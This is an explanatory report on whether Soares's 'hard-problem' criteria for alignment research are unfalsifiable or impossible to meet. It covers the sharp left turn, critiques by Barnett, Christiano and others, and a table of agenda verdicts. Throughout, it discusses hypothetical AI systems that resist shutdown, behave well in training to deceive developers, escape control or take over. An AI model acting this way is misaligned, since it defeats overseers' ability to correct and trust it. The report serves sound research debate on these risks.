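# Are the Hard-Problem Criteria for Alignment Research Unfalsifiable or Impossible to Meet?

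## What the hard-problem criteria ask of alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Researchers in the field mostly work within agendas, which are research programmes that each have a goal, a set of methods, and usually some account of how reaching the goal would make advanced AI safer. Agendas differ widely in their aims. A survey of the field, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), counts 24 agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 on the difficulty of building a system that will accept correction or shutdown.

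Alignment researchers disagree about how to judge the field's many research agendas. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since before the current wave of AI, judges an agenda by whether it addresses the "hard problem" of keeping a system directed at its intended goal when its capabilities extend far beyond what it encountered in training. (This is unrelated to the hard problem of consciousness.) The hard-problem criteria are the conditions that he and like-minded researchers apply to agendas. Critics object that nobody can check these criteria before dangerous systems exist, and that no research possible today could meet them.

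### Why capabilities might outrun alignment

A machine learning system generalizes when it performs well in situations unlike those in its training. Its capabilities are what it can do, and its alignment concerns what it uses them for. In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), Soares claimed that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, and that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn". He has in mind a system acquiring the general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, which need not involve the system rewriting its own code.

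His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it worked through hunger and the enjoyment of sex, which served reproduction well enough at the time. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, but continued to enjoy sex and invented birth control. Researchers disagree about how much this tells us about AI. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human leap in ability had causes specific to evolution. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks the analogy is weak, though he is mostly pessimistic for other reasons.

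Soares also proposes a mechanism, in which many different training tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking because those habits share a logical structure. A system that has acquired some of them therefore tends to acquire the rest, which Soares compares to sliding into a well. But this process leaves the system's goal open, and no similar process leads it towards the goal its designers prefer. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who makes the point in terms of feedback. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but it can't correct a goal that matches the intended one on every training case and departs from it elsewhere, because such a goal produces no errors during training.

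On this account, growing ability can also undermine developers' existing restraints, since a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its engineers train an AI in video games and simulations until it follows objectives written in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. They conclude that alignment was easy. After the system takes the sharp left turn, its training to accept shutdown no longer works, although its training not to deceive itself about unwelcome facts still does.

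The claim is still a prediction. As *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026) notes, the sharp gain in capability has not yet happened. Some researchers defend the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

### The three conditions

Soares's second post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), discusses how more than a dozen approaches bear on the hard problem. He regards solving that problem as necessary but not sufficient. Much of the post consists of imaginary dialogues, and he warns that he has probably misdescribed some of the people in them. He gives no checklist, but three conditions recur in his replies. This report calls them the "aim condition", the "growth condition" and the "no-assumption condition", which are not his own terms.

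An agenda meets the aim condition if achieving its stated goal would solve the hard problem or greatly reduce it. The condition does not depend on the agenda's chance of success. Soares applauds one proposal because, "if it succeeded by its own lights", it would address the problem, though he expects it to fail. Conversely, a researcher could set out to make a language model answer moral questions correctly, succeed completely, and still fail the aim condition, because the model's correct answers would be little evidence of what a far more capable successor would try to do.

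Under the growth condition, the agenda's result must keep holding as the system becomes much more capable. Soares asks anyone who wants an AI to have some desirable property how they will get the property in and how they will keep it there through the sharp left turn. In his June post, he allows one alternative, realigning the system afterwards. A modest version of the condition covers only the transition from systems that cannot reshape the world to systems that can. The strongest version requires the result to hold however capable the system becomes.

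The no-assumption condition rules out any agenda that assumes alignment will keep pace with capability. Researchers rarely state this assumption outright, and Soares finds it in more than one form. Some may assume that all of a system's capability gains come from training, so that each step that makes the system more capable also moves it a little closer to the intended goal. Soares expects many of the gains to come from elsewhere, just as much of what people can now do comes from culture and textbooks. Others may notice that capability and alignment go together in present systems and assume they will continue to. Soares calls this kind of reasoning assuming the hard problem away.

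The growth condition applies to an agenda's result, while the no-assumption condition applies to the argument for that result. A research team might seem to satisfy the growth condition by claiming that its method will work at any level of capability, when its only reason is that the method has worked so far. The no-assumption condition is meant to rule out such cases.

### Truthful AI as an example

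The first proposal Soares discusses is to train AI systems to tell the truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which makes this proposal, is concerned in large part with social standards. It warns that an AI that sells products might say whatever is most likely to lead to a sale, and that a single system could tell millions of people falsehoods tailored to each of them. It proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Institutions would certify systems and rule on disputed statements, and developers would train for truth with curated texts and human feedback. The standard concerns whether a system's statements are true rather than whether the system believes them, so one can check a statement against the world without first settling what it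 means for an AI to believe something.

Evans and colleagues hope for economic gains, better public debate and wider trust in what AI systems say. They describe truthfulness as a separate research problem from alignment, but add that the two could help each other. For example, if developers knew how to build powerful truthful systems, they might ask one which actions are aligned.

Soares takes up this last possibility in his dialogue. An imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) were truthful, its makers could ask whether it was plotting to deceive them, and if so how to fix it, early enough for the answer to be useful. Soares agrees that truthfulness would be nice to have, but asks his two questions about it, how to get it into the AGI and how to keep it there. He argues that for the proposal to make progress on the hard problem, something about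 truthfulness would have to make it more likely than other good properties to survive the great generalization of capabilities. He had not seen Cotton-Barratt suggest any such thing except when Soares raised the matter himself.

To isolate what he thinks is missing, Soares compares truthfulness with a stranger goal, an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody wants this outcome, but the task is useful because it leaves out most of what makes alignment complicated. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, so there is little room for argument about what the goal means. The machine also doesn't have to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The remaining problem is to point a very capable system at one chosen thing and have it stay pointed there. Soares believes that researchers have basically no idea how to do even this.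 They could train a system to make diamond-like objects in many environments, but he would expect it to do something else after the sharp left turn.

If someone learned to build a machine that predictably maximized diamond after its capabilities had generalized, Soares would call it an enormous advance. The same knowledge would let people direct a highly capable system at any single thing they chose, which is what he means by a solution. Truth is a harder target than diamond, because defining a truthful answer requires settling what the operators understood by it, which ways of translating the machine's concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what the machine may honestly leave out. A plan to make an AGI truthful therefore has to solve the diamond problem for a harder concept, and in Soares's view it includes no method for doing so. Its developers would also have to make the AGI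 corrigible.

Some of the three conditions count against the proposal more than others. Soares says that an AGI which predictably answered its operators truthfully would be as great an advance as the diamond machine, so truthful AI meets the aim condition on its most ambitious reading. The more modest parts of the plan do not meet it, because a regulator could enforce the standard against negligent falsehoods on every chatbot on the market without making progress on the hard problem.

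The growth condition is more troublesome. Evans and colleagues consider systems whose statements no human could evaluate unaided. They suggest bootstrapping, in which each version of a system learns to imitate the judgements of a human helped by many copies of the previous version. They also suggest training on scenarios chosen to provoke falsehoods, and tools for inspecting the mechanisms that lead a system to make a claim. If bootstrapping worked, it would provide better judges of truth, but Soares asks why a system that learned truthfulness from those judges would stay truthful after its abilities had taken it far outside anything they had judged.

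One passage in the paper conflicts with the no-assumption condition. Evans and colleagues write that as AI advances, systems will understand truth and evidence better and will generalize truthfulness more effectively across subjects. By Soares's distinction, understanding the truth is a capability, while telling it is a matter of alignment, and a system could get better at understanding the truth without becoming more truthful. But the same passage also says that truthfulness in the worst case looks hard to achieve, and that guaranteeing it would be a further challenge.

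Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments under Soares's post that *Truthful AI* had never been an attempt on the hard part of alignment. He thought that the institutions it described might leave society better placed to deal with hard challenges, and that the subject might attract talented people to questions that partly overlap with those of alignment. He considered the idea that a fully truthful AI could help align other systems secondary. He said Soares could berate him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but he rejected the charge of missing the point. His reply shows that an agenda may fail the criteria because it was aimed at something else.

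### The streetlight critique and two complaints

The criteria are part of a broader criticism of the field. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because the light is better there. Wentworth attributes this largely to selection. In his example, Alice, a newcomer to the field, spends some months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. Bob picks something easier, gets results, and keeps both his enthusiasm and his funding. Over time, the field fills with agendas on which researchers can make recognizable progress, whether or not that progress matters to humanity's survival. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might still be the right ones. For the detailed case that they are not, he refers readers to Soares's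 July post and to a series of his own. One later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritizing problems by tractability.

Unlike the drunk in the streetlight story, who knows where he dropped his keys, alignment researchers don't already know where to look, and they are meant to use the hard-problem criteria to decide. The criteria face two main objections, which also apply to the streetlight critique so far as it relies on the criteria.

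One complaint is that the criteria are unfalsifiable in any useful sense. They depend on a prediction about systems that do not exist yet, and until those systems exist, a researcher whose agenda fails the criteria cannot find out whether it has missed anything real. The other complaint is that the criteria are impossible to meet. If no research that anyone knows how to do could satisfy them, a researcher who fully accepted them would have nothing to work on.

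Either complaint could be true without the other. Suppose a mathematician proved that a certain kind of system keeps its goal through any increase in capability. Her work would satisfy all three conditions, so the criteria would be possible to meet. But if there were no way to learn in advance whether systems without such a proof would go wrong, the criteria would still be unfalsifiable. Suppose instead that researchers devised a small, safe experiment that both sides accepted as a fair model of the sharp left turn. The criteria would then be testable, but if every method anyone knew how to pursue failed the experiment, they would be impossible to meet for the time being.

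The two complaints also have different consequences if they are correct. If the criteria are unfalsifiable, there is less reason to believe they pick out a real problem. Showing that they are impossible to meet wouldn't weaken that belief, since a real problem can be beyond anyone's present means, but it would make the criteria a poor guide to choosing what to work on.

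## The objection that the criteria cannot be checked in advance

Suppose a researcher has a method that keeps language models honest, and a critic tells her that it misses the hard problem because it will stop working after the sharp left turn. She tries the method on a series of increasingly capable models, and it works on each one. Each time, the critic replies that the turn hasn't happened yet. If the method ever fails, he can count the failure as support for his view. Nothing she observes before the turn can count in her favour, and after it, if the critic is right, people may no longer be able to use what they learn.

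A field usually learns that a standard is bad when work that meets it turns out badly or work that doesn't meet it turns out well. Researchers can't observe either outcome for the hard-problem criteria until very capable systems exist. If the criteria are wrong, researchers who follow them could abandon useful work for years without anyone noticing.

### Predictions only about superintelligence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a version of this objection at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and are answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. They find no single text that unites the AI safety community, so they target the book they think comes closest, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They take its thesis to be that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very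 different from human ones, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Since the thesis concerns existing training methods, Barnett and colleagues expect evidence from existing models. In the chapter that sets out the main argument, they find a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and effectively no empirical research. They want the prediction to follow from a theory supported by evidence, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence. A theory of deep learning could gain such support by making correct predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent AI.

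Yudkowsky and Soares do offer indirect support, from human evolution. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison. They argue that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to all of a network's numerical parameters. They consider this closer to upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, a person raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. A commenter on a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that gradient descent does reach every parameter, but only through a simple measure of error and a simple update rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. The commenter concluded that developers have much less fine control than their access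 to the parameters suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way and many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could reason like this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be kind or might be plotting to poison the staff, and perhaps most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible, and they think the same of the hypothesis that today's friendly AI systems are concealing murderous aims.

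This argument is more about plausibility than testing. The poisoning hypothesis is testable, since a laboratory could analyse the cookies. It is implausible because we know a lot about coworkers, including how rarely they poison people. Nobody has a comparable record for highly capable AI. The example also leaves out the point about training. If an employer had dismissed everyone who didn't bring in cookies, the remaining staff's cookies would be weaker evidence of generosity, though they still wouldn't suggest poison. So the example shows that Yudkowsky and Soares need a positive reason to expect harmful goals, beyond counting the possible goals, but it doesn't show that their expectation is untestable.

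Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory explains events only after they have happened. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or predict that AI with today's abilities in language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. Yet, by their account, whenever new evidence seemed to contradict the two, they maintained that their theory had always been compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues do not decide whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had made them vague enough to fit anything. They compare the result to theology, which is a different criticism from calling it false. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, for example, because that belief, though false, at least starts from observation.

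This last charge is historical, so one can check it only against a record of who claimed what and when. Another commenter on the forum copy supplied part of that record. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing that trained systems would exploit flaws in their reward. The commenter cited a 1998 paper, which predates MIRI, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it circled near its starting point. A correct prediction supports a theory to the extent that people without the theory would have expected something else, and by 1998 people in the field already knew about this kind of failure.

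The essay's complaints that the theory is untestable and that it has made a failed prediction are in some tension. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would most naturally lead one to expect that people would catch present AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever do. If the theory implies this, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. The two complaints are compatible if the theory is wrong about present systems on its natural reading and makes no predictions about them on the reading its defenders now prefer. But the complaint about a failed prediction requires the theory to imply that weak systems would plot, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is mainly about what systems will do once they are strong enough to succeed.

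### From the book to the criteria

The hard-problem criteria rest on ideas related to those in the book, which Soares co-wrote, but they require a weaker assumption. The book's thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by current methods. To think the criteria worth applying, a researcher need only believe there is a serious chance that capabilities will generalize where alignment does not. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, commented under the July 2022 post that he gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and considered many other possibilities plausible. Someone with Ngo's estimate may not expect the sharp left turn to happen but can still think it important to ask whether an agenda would survive it.

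The criteria also don't require present AI systems to be hiding anything. In Soares's OpenMind story, the engineers' system really does follow its instructions before its abilities spread, so the cookie example has less force here. The corresponding claim about the coworker is that his generosity at the office tells us little about how he would behave as an absolute ruler, and a person can believe that without being paranoid.

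On the other hand, the essay's central objection applies with more force to the criteria than to the book. If systems may be thoroughly well behaved until the turn, good behaviour in any number of present systems is compatible with the prediction. One reader of the July post asked Soares what would change his mind about whether good behaviour survives the turn, or about whether the turn will happen at all. The reader suggested one possibility, the discovery that models' ability to pick up new tasks from their prompts improves smoothly and predictably as they grow. Someone who relies on the threat to reject an agenda should be able to say whether such a finding would matter.

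### What "unfalsifiable" can mean

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in 1934 as a way to distinguish scientific statements from others. A statement is falsifiable in his sense if some possible report of an observation would contradict it, even if that report is false or infeasible to obtain. Newton's law of gravitation is falsifiable because a report that a brick fell upwards when released would contradict it, although nobody expects to observe this. Whether people can carry out a test is a separate, practical question, and the answer can change. Claims about the far side of the Moon were falsifiable before there were rockets, even though nobody could go and look.

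By this standard, the prediction behind the criteria is falsifiable. If a system's capabilities generalized as widely as Soares expects, and it still pursued what its developers intended without their having done anything special to bring this about, a report of that system would contradict Soares's account of what happens by default. But nobody can test the prediction today, and the word "functionally" in Barnett and colleagues' phrase seems to allow for the difference between being falsifiable and being testable now.

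Popper also held that a theory can be unfalsifiable and still be meaningful. He complained that the psychoanalysts he met in Vienna could explain any behaviour because their theories ruled nothing out. He preferred theories whose predictions could turn out to be wrong. Defenders of a theory about alignment might fall into the same habit as the psychoanalysts. If they would treat every possible result from the next ten models as what they expected, their theory gives them no information about those models.

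People who call the hard-problem criteria unfalsifiable may be objecting to any of four things. The most natural target is the threat claim, the prediction that capabilities will generalize widely and alignment will not. This claim is empirical, and the objection applies to it directly. Soares gives no date for the change and only a rough level of ability at which it would happen, so those who hold the claim can regard each uneventful advance in AI as having come before that point.

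The criterion itself is a standard, so it is neither true nor false and cannot be falsified. A city might require its bridges to withstand a magnitude 8 earthquake. Someone could object that the requirement is pointless because no such earthquake can happen there, but that is a dispute about geology. Similarly, whether the growth condition is worth imposing depends on the threat claim. A researcher who thinks the threat very unlikely has reason to ignore the condition, but she has not falsified it.

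The verdict that a particular agenda fails is a separate claim, and people can check much of it now by reading the agenda. For example, they can apply the no-assumption condition by looking for the forbidden assumption in the agenda's argument. Rohin Shah, a researcher whom Soares paired with Ngo in the same dialogue, replied that he basically agreed that his plans did not engage much with the scenario, mostly because he did not expect it to happen. Shah accepted the verdict while rejecting the threat claim, which would be hard to do if the two were a single claim.

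Checks that don't require a superintelligence can also go against Soares. He discusses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an approach that aims to get an AI system to report what it knows, and describes it as a way to find out the moment a system starts to contemplate deception. A researcher working on ELK commented that the team explicitly did not rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. Another commenter objected that Soares had criticized imaginary paraphrases instead of quoting what people had published.

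But a critic who says "this agenda fails" may mean that nobody has given a good reason to think the method will survive a large gain in capability, and producing such a reason would settle that claim. The critic may also be predicting that the method will not survive. Soares's criticism of truthful AI is mostly of the first kind, since he asks for a reason and says he has seen none, though elsewhere he says outright that he expects a method to break. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second, and a critic who does so is no longer making a claim that people can check now.

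Finally, a claim that an agenda meets the strongest version of the growth condition covers every level of capability, so no set of experiments can establish it.

### Why a level has to be named

Popper distinguished universal statements from existential ones. A single black swan refutes the universal statement "All swans are white", but no number of white swans verifies it, because the next one might be black. That same black swan would verify the existential statement "There is a black swan", which a search that finds nothing does not refute, because the bird may be somewhere the searchers have not looked.

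Claims about alignment methods behave in the same way. Let T be a method and c a level of capability, and write H(T, c) for the statement that a system at level c, aligned by T, keeps to its intended goal. The claim that T works at every level is

∀c H(T, c)

and the claim that T fails at some level is

∃c ¬H(T, c).

The claim that T works at every level and the claim that T fails at some level are negations of each other. If developers test T at levels 1 to 20 and it works every time, either claim could still be true, since T may fail at level 21. But one clear failure at level 12 would refute the first claim and prove the second. So testing can settle the dispute in favor of the critic who believes T fails somewhere, but never in favor of the researcher who believes it works everywhere.

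In the exchange at the start of this section, the critic claimed that the method would fail at some point, and no finite run of successes could contradict him. That doesn't make his claim false, or even unlikely. People with good reasons to think a bridge would collapse under some load wouldn't change their minds because it had carried a bicycle. But the reasons for such a claim have to come from something other than the run of tests.

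The critic can make his claim easier to test by naming the capability level at which a technique will fail, rather than saying only that it will fail at some level. He might say, for example, that honesty training will have stopped working by the time a system can carry out a year-long research project in an unfamiliar science without special preparation. If honesty training still works on such a system, he is wrong, and one investigation at that level can provide evidence against his claim.

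Even then, he and the researcher would first have to agree on which trials count as a fair sample and what behaviour counts as failure. H(T, L) covers a great many situations, and a system at level L might keep to its goal in all the ones that anybody tries and abandon it in another. They would also have to agree on what counts as applying T properly, because a developer whose system goes wrong may say that her team applied T carelessly. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, so someone determined to save the hypothesis can blame one of the assumptions. Defenders and critics of T therefore both have reason to fix the conditions beforehand.

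A testable prediction may still not help researchers if testing it is dangerous. If a critic predicts that a method will fail before a misaligned system could successfully resist correction, developers can test the method, see it fail, and change their plans. If he predicts that it will fail only once such a system could resist, then a failed test is itself the accident that everyone wanted to avoid. Soares's account makes the second case the likely one, because he expects alignment to be broken by the same general ability that lets a system escape its developers' control. A critic who specifies the capability level at which this would happen has made a falsifiable prediction, but it doesn't help a researcher choose an agenda this year.

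Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between what Yudkowsky and Soares call "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when alignment must already work. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which cannot take over the world. Future AI systems could similarly be strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over, and people could observe and correct problems at that stage. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about genetically enhanced humans, who would pass through many stages before they could overpower everyone else.

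In an appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a related argument with a story about enslaved dragons that will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to manage. That seems right, but their own example, Microsoft, has much the same weakness, because it consists of people who had the usual range of human motives before they were hired. A middle range of capability gives people time to test. Whether results from that range are evidence about the most capable systems is a separate question, and success at one level does not logically establish anything about the next.

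The delay also affects optimists, who say that alignment will keep pace with capabilities at every level but have not tested this at high levels. Their one advantage is that their claim could have been refuted at each level so far.

### Christiano's demand for concreteness

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organization behind ELK, made a more careful objection than calling the criteria unfalsifiable. In a long comment under Soares's July 2022 post, he said he thought researchers should look for the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, try to solve those, and avoid becoming too pessimistic about an approach until they can see where it gets stuck. He did not ask for experiments on future systems. He suspected that Soares was relying on a rough intuition about where the hard part lies, one that had not yet had much contact "with either reality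 or with formal reasoning".

Christiano objected in particular to Soares's image of a well of capability into which a system slides. He wrote that the image would be useful only if Soares explained what the well looks like, why it poses alignment problems different from those of gradient descent, and why particular approaches would not generalize through it. He conceded that Soares might fairly find ARC's hopes for solving ELK too vague to be worth engaging with.

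ARC instead wrote down specific ways a system's abilities might reach far beyond its training. A system might have a causal model of the world that stays accurate in new circumstances, draw longer chains of valid deductions, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. For each, the researchers ask whether a proposed alignment method would generalize along with the ability. When they find a case where it would not, they add it to their list of problems.

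ELK shows the difference between the two men's approaches. It aims to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what the main system knows. ARC's researchers usually consider one step of gradient descent at a time and ask how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. If they could always do this, and started with a good reporter, then by induction the reporter would remain good through any number of steps. Such an argument can cover every level that training reaches without a test at each one, so it could support the kind of universal claim that experiments alone cannot verify.

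Soares does say where in the plan he expects trouble. In the post itself, he replies to an imaginary ELK researcher that the important gains might not come from gradient descent. He also thinks the system's concepts might suddenly become impossible for the reporter to interpret, as if someone who had learned to read the visual cortex of mammals found that one of the mammals had started doing topology.

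Christiano listed four ways the gains from elsewhere could arise. A trained system might run its own internal search for policies that work. Patterns of thought inside it might compete, with the more powerful ones spreading whether or not anyone chose them. The system might also reason about how to think better, or set up new algorithms with alignment problems of their own. He considered some of these real problems but none fatal. An aligned system that improved its own thinking, for example, would try to stay aligned, much as people who wanted to spread human DNA would try to build a culture that helped them do so. It could still fail, as people might, by inventing a way of thinking whose dangers it did not foresee.

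Christiano could not tell whether Soares's point about uninterpretable concepts went beyond saying that ELK might be unsolvable. He wanted to discuss what the system would be computing, then ask why that computation keeps tracking reality in unfamiliar conditions and whether the reporter would keep tracking it too.

Christiano listed the ways he and Soares might disagree. Soares might think that one of the four cases was much worse than Christiano did, or have other cases in mind. He might think that no single difficulty was fatal but that there were too many to solve. Or he might believe that nobody could write down a bad case now but that there was reason to expect one anyway. The charge of unfalsifiability fits this last view best, since no list of solved cases would count against it.

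Christiano anticipated a defence of it: the whole danger may lie in alien ways of thinking that work for reasons no human understands, which would make success on every example humans can write down irrelevant. He answered that researchers can write down examples of such thinking too. They can take a fact about good reasoning that people happened to discover, suppose they hadn't, and ask whether the alignment method would still work on a system that relied on it. Or they can invent a fact about causes and effects, stipulate that only the AI knows it, and ask the same question.

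### Whether the hard part can be stated at all

John Wentworth replied with what he admitted was an uncharitable summary of Christiano's view, which he took to assume that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem "is not itself the hard part". If it is, Wentworth argued, researchers who work only on what they can already state will fail more or less automatically, or at best approach the real problem very slowly. He agreed that it is easy to lose touch with reality when thinking about a problem one can't yet define, but he didn't see how that made the work avoidable.

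He also thought that researchers can have good evidence before they can state it precisely. Someone who examines many alignment strategies will keep noticing similar obstacles, and should try to find a general description that covers them. In the meantime, it is reasonable to dismiss most strategies that do nothing about those obstacles. He compared waiting for a precise statement to claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial has reported. He added that focusing on concrete difficulties would tend to produce strategies that ignore the dangers nobody has thought of.

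Christiano replied that Wentworth had mistaken concreteness for formality. He considered a difficulty concrete if people can discuss it through examples of how it makes particular approaches fail, can point to where it will appear when they break a plan into parts, and would revise their view if it did not appear there. Researchers can meet this standard with a plan on paper, without a formal definition or a running experiment. Something must still be able to count against the researchers' view, so the standard is similar to Popper's demand for falsifiability, but weaker.

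He accepted generalizing from a pattern of failures, which he said was close to what ARC did every day. But he did not think the idea of the sharp left turn had come from such a pattern. The existing strategies he knew of failed in more basic ways, and he could describe specifically how each one failed. A system might behave well in training in order to deceive its developers. It might think in concepts that do not match human ones, so that it is unclear what an honest answer would be. In a debate between AI systems with a human judge, the debaters might exploit the judge's weaknesses. He knew of no strategy that avoided all such failures but still failed for a vaguer reason that could only be called a sharp left turn. He thought that if the difficulty was real, someone should be able to show how it arises in any particular case.

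Christiano offered a parable about the dangers nobody has thought of. A cryptographer notices that an eavesdropper can sit between two people and impersonate each of them to the other, so he starts building a better system for distributing keys. A sceptic tells him that this attack is not the real difficulty, that security is simply hard, and that he is neglecting unknown risks for known ones. Christiano granted that distributing keys does not solve security and that the parable was not a fair summary of Wentworth's view. But he thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on particular risks.

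Wentworth called this a good reply and basically accepted it, but he kept his own approach. Another participant worried that someone following that approach could spend unlimited time trying to state a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth answered that if the problem isn't real, the researcher probably won't see a pattern of failures in the first place, and if they imagine one, trying to formalize it should reveal the mistake. He thought Christiano was ignoring a whole class of useful evidence.

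I would put the remaining disagreement this way: 

Unlike Christiano, Wentworth would let an intuition about the hard part guide research for some time before anyone can show that difficulty arising in a particular plan. Soares's criticism of ELK partly meets Christiano's standard. Soares says where the trouble should appear, but not what the system would be computing when it does, or what finding would change his mind.

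### Knowledge without experiments

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher interested in how the field produces knowledge, questions whether experiment should have the privileged position the objection gives it. He compares alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or try drugs against it. Scientists normally test their models against the world, and engineers build something, see how it fails and rebuild it, but neither can do this directly with a technology that doesn't exist. Shimi still wants people to borrow from science and engineering, but he thinks they must be more careful than usual about what a result shows, and should use every other way of gaining knowledge they can find.

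Many of his examples come from theoretical computer science, where researchers often learn about problems they cannot solve. One technique is reduction. If solving problem A would also solve problem B, and B is impossible, then A is impossible too. Soares's diamond example has this form, with truth as A and diamond as B, although he claims only that nobody yet knows how to solve B.

People can challenge a reduction without running an experiment. A commenter on Soares's post did so by suggesting that the way to keep a system on course might depend on which values its developers want to give it. In that case, good work on teaching an AI human values might address the hard problem but be of little use for specifying a simple goal such as making diamond, so diamond would not be the easier case.

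Shimi also draws a comparison with the barriers around P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Complexity theorists have proved that certain techniques cannot answer this question by themselves, so a newcomer with a proposed proof can check at once whether it relies only on those techniques. Shimi thinks the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's competence does not determine its goals, similarly helps alignment researchers spot arguments that a capable AI will be good simply because it is capable. The no-assumption condition works in much the same way.

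Shimi's defence answers people who dismiss an argument merely because it involves no experiment. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay made the same point more bluntly, calling it silly to answer a logical argument about future systems by saying there is no empirical evidence. The defence also supports judging an agenda by the steps in its argument. It supports the threat claim much less, because a valid argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true, and the premises here concern how real systems will develop. Complexity theorists proved their barriers, but nobody has proved that alignment will fall behind capability. An agenda that assumes alignment will keep pace therefore relies on a step that is unsupported but has not been shown to be false.

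## The objection that no workable research could pass

The claim that no research can meet the criteria is false if taken literally. In his July 2022 post, Soares reviewed the main alignment agendas of the time, and some of them passed. The table gives eight of his verdicts. He doesn't sort his reasons under the three conditions, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Agenda | Aim | Soares's verdict | What decided it |
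|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | Train a second component to report what the main system knows | Misses the hard problem | No-assumption condition: the plan works only if most gains in ability come from gradual training |
| AI services (Eric Drexler) | Divide AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own | Tries to avoid the problem | Aim condition: success would remove the need for a solution without supplying one |
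| Evan Hubinger's training approach | Find a training method that makes AI both capable and aligned, then publish it | Misses | No-assumption condition: it takes for granted that capability and alignment stay linked |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | Find a common mathematical format for concepts and use it to read an AI's concepts | Addresses a large part of the problem, though he expects it to fail | Aim condition, which it meets |
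| Interpretability | Understand what happens inside AI systems | Current work is useful support; much more ambitious work would count | Aim condition: current goals are too modest |
| Concept extrapolation (Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman) | Have a system extend its intended goal correctly when its picture of the world changes | Mostly misses; a more ambitious version might help | Growth condition: he sees no link from present experiments to very capable systems |
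| Political coordination (Andrew Critch) | Get AI developers or governments to agree not to race | Helpful, but no attempt at the technical problem | Aim condition |
| Theoretical work of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant | Clear up basic confusions about minds and optimization | Addresses part of the problem, too slowly | Aim condition, which it meets |

### How the agendas passed or failed

Soares doubts that ELK's reporter could keep up with a system whose abilities suddenly spread. If it did, the reporter would itself be a very capable system that had gone through the sharp left turn, and he would ask how its developers had kept it reporting accurately, the same question he asked about truthful AI. On his account, ELK therefore fails either way. A researcher on the project replied that ELK was never intended to deal with the sharp left turn.

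Soares reports a conversation in which Hubinger observed that present systems' values are hard to separate from their capabilities and training. By this account, Hubinger thought it would therefore be enough to find and publish one training method that produces capable, aligned AI, since hardly anyone would go out of their way to misalign their own system. Soares objected that this makes the task harder, because the method would have to keep a system aligned through the sharp left turn whenever anybody used it, and everybody would then have to adopt it. One commenter thought this objection was misdirected, because Hubinger seemed to be discussing how to spread a solution once someone had found it, and had published other proposals for finding one.

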